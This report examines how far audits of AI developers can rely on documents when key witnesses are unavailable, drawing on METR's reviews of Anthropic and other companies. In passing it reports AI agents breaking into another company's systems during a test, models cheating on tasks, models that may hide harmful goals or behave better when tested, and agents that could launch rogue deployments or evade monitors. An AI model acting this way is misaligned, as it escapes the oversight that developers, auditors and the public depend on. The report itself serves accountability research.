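# Auditing AI developers from documents alone, and how far findings can be trusted when key witnesses are unavailable

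## What is a document-only audit, and when is a witness unavailable?

An audit is a systematic check, by a qualified party, of whether the evidence shows that stated claims are true or standards are met. Accountants audit company books, and other specialists audit banks, nuclear plants and airlines. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, have recently begun to allow similar checks, mostly under private contracts whose terms the public seldom sees. An auditor might check whether a developer follows its safety framework, its own policy on which dangers it will test its models for and what it will do if a model proves dangerous. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) reported that twelve companies had published a framework as of May 2025, and that customers, governments and even many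 of the companies' own employees often cannot tell whether staff follow it.

A document-only audit relies entirely on records and written answers supplied by the company, with no interviews, live observation or tests by the auditor. An unavailable witness is a person with first-hand knowledge whom the auditor cannot question, for whatever reason. Unavailable witnesses often lead to document-only audits, because an auditor who cannot question people relies on their documents instead. But a witness can also be unavailable in an audit that includes interviews, for example when the auditor interviews a dozen people but cannot reach the engineer who ran the test.

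### Audits, evaluations and investigations

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that run them. Verification is narrower and checks whether a specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used to train a model. In this scheme, an audit of a frontier developer does both and depends on access to information that the company does not publish.

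An evaluation usually tests a model, for example on whether it can write working code to break into a computer. The evaluator mainly needs the model itself, ideally with the safeguards switched off. An audit requires more from the company, because the auditor wants to know whether staff ran the tests that the framework requires, who saw the results, and whether that person had the power to stop the release. Answering those questions takes internal records and time with the people who made the decisions.

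Homewood and colleagues prefer the word "review" for checks against a company's voluntary policy, and keep "audit" for more formal work, which typically gives higher assurance (more confidence that the conclusion is correct). They also separate compliance, whether the company followed its framework, from adequacy, whether the framework is good enough to control the risk, since a company can comply fully with a weak policy. Much of the outside work on AI developers is called review, but a reviewer who sees only documents has the same difficulties as an auditor who does.

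An investigation starts from an event and asks what happened and why. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while working on a cybersecurity test. The Decoder reported that METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, then urged companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in more depth. For this incident, OpenAI let in two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, for a total of six days. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI set the dates in scope, which did not include its own handling of the incident.

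An investigator needs every record from a few particular days, so the developer has to preserve and hand over material it might otherwise delete. An auditor more often needs a fair sample of ordinary practice. Losing a witness tends to hurt an investigation more than an audit, since only a handful of people may have been present for the events.

### Four kinds of evidence

The US Government Accountability Office sets standards for government auditors. Its *Requirements* on evidence distinguish physical evidence, which auditors gather by inspecting or watching things themselves, from documents and testimony. For AI developers, it helps to separate the auditor's own tests from observation, which makes four kinds of evidence.

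Documents are information that already exists in recorded form. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work, using an unredacted copy of the report and other materials that Anthropic supplied.

Testimony is what people tell the auditor. In October 2025, METR reviewed a similar Anthropic report on older models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes a one-to-one interview with an employee, which METR used to check the company's written answers.

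Direct observation means the auditor watches the work. Homewood and colleagues describe the walkthrough, in which a reviewer follows a workflow from start to finish and notes each step and who is responsible for it. At an AI developer, that could mean sitting with the staff who take a new model through release approval.

The auditor's own tests produce evidence that the company has not handled, although the company usually has to grant access to the model. In the 2025 review, METR drew on its earlier measurements of the length of software tasks that Claude models could complete. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to go further and rerun a sample of a developer's internal evaluations to see whether staff conducted them as described. In this method, called re-performance, the auditor independently repeats a test or control and compares the result with the company's.

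A company's written reply to an auditor's questionnaire arrives as a file alongside the minutes and logs, but GAO classes questionnaires as testimony. This makes sense because someone composed the reply for the auditor after the events, knowing what was at stake, whereas someone makes a contemporaneous record when the event happens. A document-only audit can therefore contain a good deal of testimony, all from people the auditor never meets.

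### What a developer has on file

Homewood and colleagues sort an auditor's sources into four tiers. Structural sources show how the company intends to govern itself, and procedural sources show how it turns those intentions into rules and steps. Operational sources cover what staff do day to day, and technical sources come from the models and the systems around them. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) uses the same tiers for a company's own internal auditors, who report to its board. The tiers include interviews and tests, but even without these a developer has at least eight kinds of record.

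| Record | What it contains | How it comes about |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Dangers to test for, thresholds, promised safeguards | Managers write it in advance, largely for the public |
| Risk report | The developer's own argument, with evidence, about how dangerous its models are | Staff write it after testing, for readers inside and outside |
| Release checklist | Steps to finish before release, with names, dates and signatures | Staff fill it in as the release approaches |
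| Decision record | Who decided what, and on what grounds (minutes, approval emails) | Someone writes it at the decision or soon after |
| Incident report | What went wrong, the cause and the response | Staff write it afterwards, sometimes those involved |
| Training and monitoring logs | Events in training runs and in deployed systems | Software writes them automatically |
| Internal messages | Emails, chat threads and tickets | Staff write them to each other while working |
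| Agent transcript | An AI system's reasoning, messages and actions during a task | Software records it as the task runs |

Published risk reports and incident reports draw on much more evidence than their readers can see. When METR and an internal Anthropic team reviewed Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report, the company gave them evidence beyond the published text. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI staff reconstructed what the agents had done, and the company hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings.

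The records that reveal most about daily practice are often the ones that companies guard most closely. Homewood and colleagues rate process documents as low in confidentiality, approval emails and escalation threads as medium, and system logs, evaluation results and operational messages as high. Companies have reason to be cautious, since an Amazon Web Services insider who noticed a misconfiguration during a security compliance review later used it to get into the cloud storage of the bank Capital One. Access also takes staff time, and legal teams may have to supervise what goes out. Giving auditors a bundle of documents that one senior employee can assemble is cheaper and safer for the company than hosting them for a month, and it lets the company choose which documents they see.

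Homewood and colleagues warn that staff who expect a reviewer to read their private messages may censor themselves or move sensitive conversations somewhere that leaves no record.

### How a witness becomes unavailable

Courts normally want to hear a person testify before they rely on that person's words, so they have had to define when a witness is unavailable. Under Rule 804 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, as set out in Indiana University's *Rule 804. Exceptions*, witnesses are unavailable if the court exempts them because a privilege applies, they refuse to testify despite a court order, they do not remember, death or illness prevents them from testifying, or they are absent and the party that wants to use their statement has tried reasonable means to bring them in. A party cannot benefit from the rule if it wrongfully caused the absence to prevent the witness from testifying.

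Indiana University's *The Unavailability Exceptions in Rule 804* explains that a witness who claims a privilege or refuses to testify becomes unavailable only after a judge upholds the privilege, or orders the witness to testify and the witness still refuses. An auditor working under a contract with an AI company has no judge. When a person declines to talk, the auditor usually has to accept the refusal and cannot find out whether the reason for it is good.

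For an auditor the list of causes is also longer, and they differ in who could remove them.

A witness may refuse on principle, out of dislike for the auditor, or for lack of time, and only the witness can change that. A witness may also have resigned or been dismissed. The company can then no longer tell them to attend, but the auditor can still write to them. Confidentiality terms bind both current and former staff. Homewood and colleagues note that employees may worry about breaching their contracts by talking to a reviewer, and suggest that management spell out what the agreements cover. The company could also waive the terms for the audit, so this is one of the easier obstacles to remove if the company is willing.

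Lawyers' advice against speaking freely is harder to overcome. A review can show that a company knew of a possible harm and did nothing, which may help establish negligence in a later lawsuit, so lawyers have reason to keep people quiet or have them answer only in writing. That advice is firmer when there is a parallel criminal case, because anyone who might face charges risks giving prosecutors evidence with every answer. Such a witness may stay silent until the case ends, long after the audit is due.

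A witness who fears reprisal may turn up but say little. Homewood and colleagues list retaliation by managers or peers and the wish to protect high pay among the reasons staff hold back. English criminal courts can admit a written statement from a witness who is too afraid to testify, and Expert Witness, a British directory of experts, notes that the legal meaning of fear is broad enough to include fear of financial loss. This matters for employees whose wealth is tied up in company shares. GAO treats testimony as more reliable when people may speak freely than when someone may have intimidated them, so interviewing a frightened employee can give the auditor little more than having no interview at all.

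A witness can be unavailable because the company chooses who is interviewed and offers other people instead. This differs from the other causes because the witness may be willing, well informed and on site. No court rule on absent witnesses quite fits this case, since nobody has refused anything. Death is the only cause of unavailability that cannot be reversed.

These causes leave an auditor in one of three positions. In the first, there is no witness at all, so nobody can explain what an abbreviation in the records meant, or whether a tick stood for "checked" or "not applicable".

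When the company chooses the witnesses, the auditor may get honest and useful answers but cannot know what the people left out would have added. METR tried to reduce this problem in 2025. Anthropic posted an open call on its internal chat system for volunteers with relevant knowledge, and METR could contact the volunteers and other employees privately. Volunteers are also a selected group, though the company does not select them. By the time of publication, METR had interviewed only one person and noticed no substantial inconsistency between that account and the company's written answers.

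Written answers give the auditor fixed wording that others can check, which is why METR asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers. But several people may have drafted a reply, a lawyer may have trimmed it, and a vague phrase stays vague until the next exchange of letters. On one technical point, Anthropic first wrote that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to hide its intentions from people who monitor that reasoning. The answer could have been sincere, but when METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

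### A sign-off with no one to ask

An imaginary developer's safety framework requires a named manager to review the results of dangerous-capability tests and sign a checklist before any release. The company releases a model and states publicly that the manager completed the safety sign-off first. An auditor asks for proof. The manager has since left, and the auditor does not know whether the departure was related to the release. The company can offer only the checklist, with every box ticked, a signature, and a date one day before the release.

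As with any document, an auditor can ask whether that checklist is authentic, whether the set of documents is complete, and whether the checklist's content is true. Auditors have long used similar criteria. According to Graduate School USA's *Evidence Tests, Types, and Sources in Government Auditing*, audit literature describes reliable evidence as "accurate, complete, and authentic".

Authenticity means that a document is what it appears to be, for example that the named manager signed the form on the stated date and no one has changed it since. A scanned signature or an editable file leaves room for doubt about each point.

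Completeness concerns everything else the company may hold, which could include an earlier version with one box empty, an email in which the manager asked for another week, or a second checklist for a variant of the model that went out later. Brundage and colleagues call the hardest version of this the completeness problem, which is confirming that the company has left out nothing material. An auditor can ask the company to confirm this, but would still be relying on the company's word. For example, METR's questionnaire to Anthropic included the assumption that researchers there knew of nothing else essential to judging the model's dangerous abilities.

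A record is true if what it describes happened. Suppose a manager's signed checklist has a tick beside "test results reviewed". The manager may have spent two days on the results, skimmed a one-page summary, or ticked the box because the launch was the next morning. In each case the signature would be genuine, and the file could be complete. Conversely, if a clerk lost the original and made a new form with a copied signature, the checklist would be a forgery even if the review took place as the company claims. The auditor therefore has to assess authenticity, completeness and truth separately, and the manager is the best source on what they had read before signing.

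## What evidence have outside reviews of AI developers relied on so far?

METR usually says what a company gave it, whom it spoke to and what it had to leave out, so readers can compare the evidence behind its reviews. *Updates*, METR's dated list of its publications, shows that METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. In the same period, METR also published a report on four companies and an assessment of how fast Anthropic's research is speeding up. METR had far more access by the end of that period, and Anthropic also kept far more of the evidence from the public.

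### Two reviews of sabotage risk

In October 2025 METR checked Anthropic's claim that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model planting hidden flaws in code or tampering with its successors' training data. It argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

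Anthropic gave a small METR team the full draft on 20 August 2025, along with the passages it proposed to redact before publication. METR also received a draft review by Anthropic's internal Alignment Stress-Testing team, samples of data from earlier tests of the models' behaviour, and the internal evidence behind Anthropic's ruling that Opus 4 had not crossed one of its thresholds for autonomous ability. Anthropic let METR talk to Apollo Research, an outside organisation that had tested an early version of Opus 4 and could describe what it had seen firsthand. All the other evidence listed here came from Anthropic.

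METR's questionnaire, which it calls an assurance checklist, listed assumptions that METR's conclusions depended on. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain why. One assumption was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous ability. METR published the checklist but not the answers, so readers don't know most of what Anthropic replied. The main exception is the answer about training pressure on the model's written reasoning, which Anthropic had to correct.

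METR followed up on five topics, and Anthropic answered partly in writing and partly in calls. Some answers were much harder to check than others. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model, based on an estimate of effective compute, which is roughly the computing power needed to match a model's performance using a fixed set of methods. It shared the estimate and some of the method, but METR could not directly verify the figures. METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report or the documents behind it. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of breaches of its safety framework related to sabotage. An employee could still have had a concern and not reported it, and METR had completed only one confidential interview that might have revealed one.

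METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might pursue harmful goals without writing anything down, in which case tests that rely on its written reasoning would miss them. The training pressure that Anthropic had at first called negligible strengthened this objection. METR thought the model's limited abilities still made serious sabotage unlikely. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The final version lists 9 minor and 3 significant issues, partly because Anthropic revised its report in response.

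Anthropic's redactions were small. They covered how it filters training data, how it trains its models, how its model generations differ, and the state of its internal research. METR read both the redacted and unredacted versions and confirmed that Anthropic had marked every cut. It said that only two cuts mattered to its assessment, the compute estimate and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. Readers who cannot see the missing text therefore have an outside reviewer's word that it would not reveal a different conclusion. Anthropic also had the right to review METR's text before publication, and changed nothing. However, METR judged that its practices at the time would not be reliable if a developer tried to game the review.

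METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and took about three weeks, compared with more than two months for the first review. Anthropic again supplied the unredacted report and a draft of its internal team's review. METR asked questions in a shared Slack channel and in comments on the draft. It requested clarification or more information on more than two dozen points, some of which took several rounds of messages. METR's appendix on the process mentions no interviews or assurance checklist, so the testimony in this review appears to have been entirely written.

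Anthropic's main evidence that Opus 4.6 fell short of a key threshold was a survey of 16 of its own employees, none of whom thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. METR compared this with the system card, the technical document Anthropic published with the model, which reported that three of the employees had first called this likely and two had thought it was already possible. All five changed their answers after someone followed up with them. METR thought the follow-up might have put pressure on them, but could not tell how much without a fuller description of it. The five employees could have said whether they had reconsidered or given in to pressure, but METR did not report speaking to them. METR needed no special access to notice the discrepancy, since Anthropic had published the first answers.

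The private messages eased some of METR's concerns and raised others. Anthropic had scanned its training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model learns by trial and error, for incentives to seek power. It told METR privately that the scan had failed on 4% of them and that staff had checked those by hand. After seeing this and other details, METR downgraded its complaint from significant to minor. Anthropic also disclosed flaws in an experiment on whether the model could carry out a hidden side task without a monitor noticing, and said the model had probably done worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in other experiments. METR dropped another complaint because of an explanation it did not publish, so readers cannot judge that explanation.

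METR also had evidence from its own task-length measurements. It found 5 attempts in which Opus 4.5 cheated and 19 in which Opus 4.6 did, though it warned that the set-up and the checks for cheating differed between the two. These and other examples of misbehaviour led METR to suspect that Anthropic's tests had missed similar problems. It also thought the model might have behaved better because it recognised that it was being tested. METR therefore marked itself "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide harmful goals from those tests.

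Even so, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's own misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". It said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Part of its confidence therefore came from public evidence that would not exist for an unreleased model.

Anthropic cut five passages from the public risk report, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR accepted all five cuts, although it thought Anthropic could have published some of the information in one of them with little downside. Anthropic could also have vetoed METR's entire review but did not. METR did reword one minor point to reveal less about changes to the model's training.

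METR wrote two versions of this review because Anthropic revised its report after seeing a draft. The revisions removed two significant issues and six minor ones. METR (2026) recommends the earlier version, which covers the report as Anthropic first sent it. Someone who read only the later version could miss how much Anthropic improved the report after METR objected. In a May 2026 review of a different Anthropic risk report, on automated research, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

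### Four companies at once

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was the first of these reviews to cover several developers at once, and it relied much more on testing. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. They also supplied non-public information about those models' capabilities, how staff used and monitored AI internally, and the pace of progress.

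METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that in February and March 2026 the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust against efforts to shut them down. METR based this on its tests of internal and public models, what the companies told it, and published material. It also drew on a recent exercise in which one of its staff spent three weeks inside Anthropic trying to defeat some of the systems that monitor the company's agents. METR says this uncovered several new vulnerabilities. Because they were new, a company's description of its monitoring could hardly have revealed them.

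The companies had less control over the final report than Anthropic had over the earlier reviews. They could approve or withhold their own non-public information, but none could veto the report. METR sent them a near-final draft a week before publication to notify them, not to ask for approval.

METR also disclosed weaknesses in the arrangement. Any company could withdraw silently, for any reason, until it had approved the use of its information, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. Companies could redact or anonymise details, and METR flagged this only where it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some interesting supporting details were left out without comment. METR also held back some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment, and tried not to invite comparisons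 between companies.

METR said it made some of these choices because it needs to stay on good terms with the companies, whose cooperation it depends on, but it stood by its conclusions. The report is therefore better evidence about the four companies as a group than about any one of them, and the absence of criticism of a particular company does not show that the company did well.

### One document, then eleven weeks of access

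On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR employees now had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems much like that of its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that METR could publish its assessments without prior approval. Anthropic could still redact limited material, such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model design.

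Five days later METR published a review on the old terms, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Its only evidence was the company's own written argument, an internal risk report from August 2026, so it comes closest of all METR's reviews to a document-only audit. The reviewers called their work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had engaged them before it announced the new arrangements, and it could have vetoed or redacted the review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

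METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that its models' misalignment (their pursuing goals that their developer did not intend) posed a low risk of catastrophic harm as of July 2026. METR based this view mainly on the models' limited abilities, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Jurkovic and colleagues called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. The reviewers largely judged whether the report's argument supported its conclusion, which a reader with the right expertise can do from the document alone. Checking whether Anthropic had described its tests and incidents correctly would have required evidence beyond the report.

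The internal version included examples that Anthropic had left out of the published report, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In 2025, by contrast, METR had found that Anthropic's cuts made little difference.

Anthropic gave much more access for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how far AI was speeding up its own research, because such a speed-up could cause dangerous abilities to appear suddenly. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly to analyse data.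 The internal data covered training methods, computing power, test scores for unreleased models, and the company's forecasts for future ones.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate relied on an index that Anthropic uses to combine scores from many tests. Since October 2025, that index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny reported that other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%, but called this substantially uncertain.

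Interviews were of limited help in estimating the size of the speed-up. Staff described dramatic gains from using AI, but METR found these reports hard to interpret. People are poor at estimating how long their work would have taken without a tool they use every day, so fifteen sincere accounts can all be off in the same direction. The index was also limited, because it measures tasks with checkable answers and may miss changes in other kinds of work.

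METR also looked for bottlenecks, such as a shortage of computing power, that might stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. It found no significant ones, but said it was not confident in this assessment because its understanding of several possible bottlenecks had changed more than once as Anthropic supplied more detail. A team that had stopped after the first batch of documents might have reported one of those earlier views without knowing it was wrong.

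On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on the private version of the August 2026 report and on the internal data. Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

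METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. It also found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A reviewer could see without a witness that either the public sentence or the private estimate expressed much more doubt than the other, but only by having access to both.

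### What readers can check

The November assessment was also the one from which Anthropic withheld the most. The company redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. But he said the details were commercially sensitive, and that publishing what drives the speed-up would show others how to go faster, worsening the risks that METR worries about.

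That argument is stronger here than for most company secrets, because the sensitive material and the dangerous material are largely the same. It is also convenient for Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public and had competitors to stay ahead of. An outsider cannot tell how much each reason contributed without seeing what Anthropic removed.

METR could say when a redaction had affected its findings, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It said the public would have to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal. Much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. Other experts had no chance to interpret this evidence and might have reached different conclusions.

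| METR's work | Documents | Written answers | Interviews | METR's own tests | Redactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted risk report, draft internal review, sample test data | Assurance checklist, some follow-up replies | One, plus calls with staff | Earlier measurements of task length | Small cuts to the risk report; checklist answers unpublished |
| March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted risk report, draft internal review | Replies on more than two dozen points | None described | Task length, cheating, preliminary results from other tests | Five passages in the risk report; one point in the review reworded |
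| Frontier Risk Report, four companies | Non-public information on models, internal use and monitoring | Not listed separately | None listed | Tests of internal and public models | Companies could cut or anonymise details; METR flagged only the most relevant cuts |
| October 2026, misalignment | Internal risk report only | None | None | None | None to the review; some examples missing from the public risk report |
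| November 2026, research acceleration | Private risk report, extensive internal data | Staff surveys | About fifteen | Own analysis of Anthropic's data | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

In these cases, the most thorough reviews were the hardest for outsiders to check, while the review based on a single document was published with nothing removed. This pattern comes from a handful of reviews, nearly all of one company, but there is reason to expect it elsewhere. A company that shows an evaluator its most sensitive data will want to keep most of it private, whereas a review of a finished report contains little that the company has not already decided how to present. More access can therefore make METR's conclusion more reliable while leaving everyone else with less evidence than METR had.

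### Ratings from public documents

Some outside assessments need no inside access. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, publishes an AI Safety Index in which independent experts give AI companies letter grades. The experts work mainly from public material and an optional company survey. This lets the institute cover companies that would never give METR access, and readers can check much of the evidence themselves.

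A grade mixes how safely a company behaves with how much it publishes, so a careful company that discloses little can look worse than a careless one with good documents. The survey fills some gaps, but the companies answer it themselves, and the panel has no internal records to check their answers against.

Anthropic's August 2026 report shows what such a panel could miss. Members reading the public version would have learned that the speed-up had not yet reached a factor of two, but they could not have known that the company privately thought it plausible that it had. They could have found the five changed answers in the staff survey for Opus 4.6, as METR did, by comparing two public documents. Public ratings work best on inconsistencies in what a company has published and can do little about facts it has withheld.

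### Auditors by 31 December

Anthropic, OpenAI and other leading companies signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026 and promised, among other voluntary commitments, to bring in independent external auditors. Reuters reported in December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026.

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* noted that the companies still have considerable control over what outsiders can look at, which risks they investigate and what reaches the public. Anthropic and OpenAI have separately promised to take in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company temporarily, with access to its internal systems. Anthropic has said that its evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's and will be able to speak to staff. It has also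 acknowledged that nobody has yet settled the standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding.

Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm that it will pay directly and with which it already runs a joint business group. According to Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. METR took no money for its November work. Compared with an unpaid evaluator, a firm with contracts to protect has more to lose by publishing something its client dislikes.

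The commitment to hire an auditor allows very different kinds of work. A company could give its auditor one internal report to read, as Anthropic did for the October 2026 review, or eleven weeks with its data and staff. Reuters also reported a second deadline, 31 January 2027, for minimum standards on the companies' internal controls, by which time the auditors should have been in place for a month.

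## What can documents prove on their own?

Auditors now starting work at AI companies will have to decide how much weight to give the documents they receive. Financial auditors, government auditors and courts have long had rules for this, and those rules have much in common.

### How auditing standards rank evidence

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Under its standard on audit evidence, *AS 1105*, a knowledgeable source outside the company is more reliable than a source inside it. Evidence the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly, and an original document is more reliable than a copy. The company's own records are more reliable when it has effective controls over them.

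GAO ranks evidence in much the same way in its standards, the Yellow Book. It adds that an unbiased witness with direct knowledge is more reliable than one who is biased or has only partial knowledge.

Auditors in Ireland and many other countries follow International Standard on Auditing 500. The Irish version, IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 500* (2023), also ranks documents above spoken evidence, unlike the PCAOB and GAO lists. Its example is that notes written during a meeting are more reliable than a later spoken account of it. A memo that the company wrote for the auditor six months after the meeting would be a document, but not a contemporaneous record.

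The IAASB's draft replacement for the international standard on audit evidence, *Proposed International Standard on Auditing 500 (Revised)* (2026), is open for comment until 15 December 2026. The IAASB's *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* lists a new definition of audit evidence that takes account of digital records.

These rankings have exceptions, as IAASA and GAO both warn. For example, an outsider who has never seen how a developer approves a release is a less reliable source on that process than the employee who runs it.

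Auditors use the term "inquiry" for gathering evidence by asking people questions, whether spoken or written. The PCAOB does not accept inquiry of a company's staff alone as enough to conclude that a control is effective. A control is a step meant to prevent or catch errors, such as a second person checking a payment. If an AI developer answers fifty written questions, all fifty answers are inquiry, and under the PCAOB standard more evidence of the same type cannot make up for its poor quality.

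Outside evidence can also become less reliable when it passes through the company being audited. If a developer forwards an electronic copy of an outside laboratory's test report, the PCAOB expects auditors to learn how the company received and stored the file, and then to test whether anyone there changed it or whether the company's controls would have prevented changes. Asking the laboratory for its own copy is often simpler. Similarly, METR heard about an early version of Claude Opus 4 directly from Apollo Research in 2025.

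Financial auditors can check a company's record of a payment with its bank and its customer. When a manager at an AI developer approves a model for release, the only records are usually the developer's own. Cloud providers can confirm how much computing power they sold, and outside evaluators can confirm what they found, but few other outsiders could confirm anything. Most of the evidence about safety decisions therefore comes from the developer itself, a kind of source that all three standards rank low.

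### Why courts accept records without their authors

American courts normally require witnesses to testify in person, under oath, and to answer questions from the other side. Hearsay is a statement made outside the courtroom that a party offers to prove that its contents are true. Judges exclude it unless an exception applies. The committee that drafted the federal rules explained the exceptions in notes reprinted in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Article VIII. Hearsay* (2013). The committee thought that some hearsay is better than live testimony, and that excluding all hearsay would often leave a court with no evidence.

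Rule 803(6), the hearsay exception for business records, applies whether or not the record's author could testify. *Article VIII. Hearsay (Rules 801-807)* requires that someone with knowledge made the record, or supplied the information for it, at or near the time of the events it describes. The organisation must have kept the record in the course of a regular activity and must make such records as a regular practice. A custodian or another qualified person who knows how the organisation keeps its records must still confirm all this, by testifying or in a written certificate.

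According to the drafting committee, lawyers have argued that business records can be trusted because businesses check them systematically, the people who make them every day form habits of precision, the business relies on them, and employees have a duty to get them right. A payroll clerk who enters the wrong hours, for example, will soon be told. At an AI developer, these reasons apply well to a monitoring log that engineers use each day to keep a system running, but less well to a safety checklist that nobody opens again after the release, because nobody would notice a mistake in it.

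The best-known refusal is *Palmer v. Hoffman*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1943 after a collision at a railway crossing. The train's engineer had reported on the accident but had since died, so nobody could question him. The railway's trustees wanted to use the report in their defence, but the Supreme Court upheld its exclusion because its purpose was to help with the lawsuit and had little to do with running trains. The appeals court had called the engineer's statement "dripping with motivations to misrepresent". A dissenting judge there objected that a court could exclude almost any grocer's account book on that basis, since most business records favour the business. The committee accepted that self-interest alone had never been a ground for exclusion, but it let judges refuse a record when its source or other circumstances make it untrustworthy.

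Since 2014, the party opposing a business record has had to show that the record is untrustworthy. That party may not need further evidence if the other side prepared the record for an expected lawsuit and the record favours that side (Michigan Bar Journal, 2014).

Courts also refuse records when the original source had no duty to be accurate. In *Johnson v. Lutz* (1930), a New York court excluded a police report because it included information from a bystander who, unlike the officer, was not reporting as part of a job. Similarly, if a user complains that a chatbot gave dangerous advice and the developer's staff copy the complaint into an incident log, the log is good evidence that the developer received the complaint but weak evidence that the user was right.

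A release checklist that staff complete for every model looks like an ordinary business record. A risk report is more like the railway engineer's statement if the developer writes it to persuade outsiders that its models are safe, and so is an incident report written when lawsuits seem likely. Some courts have accepted legally required accident reports, reasoning that the author was not writing for the lawsuit. By the same reasoning, an incident report that a developer must file with a regulator would deserve somewhat more trust than one it chose to publish.

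Hearsay rules are much looser when someone uses a company's documents against it. A statement an employee made about their work while employed there is not hearsay if an opponent offers it against the company, even if the employee has since left. An auditor can reason similarly, because a company has little reason to invent evidence that damages it. METR, for example, used Anthropic's private figures to challenge the wording of Anthropic's public risk report.

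When a judge admits a record, the jury can still disbelieve it. An auditor has no separate stage for admitting evidence and must decide directly how much each document supports a claim.

### Which claims documents can support

An auditor can usually confirm from the document alone that a policy exists. If a developer claims that its safety framework requires tests for cyberattack abilities before every release, the auditor can look for that requirement. The main risk is reading the wrong version, since developers revise their frameworks, but a dated public copy will often show which version was in force.

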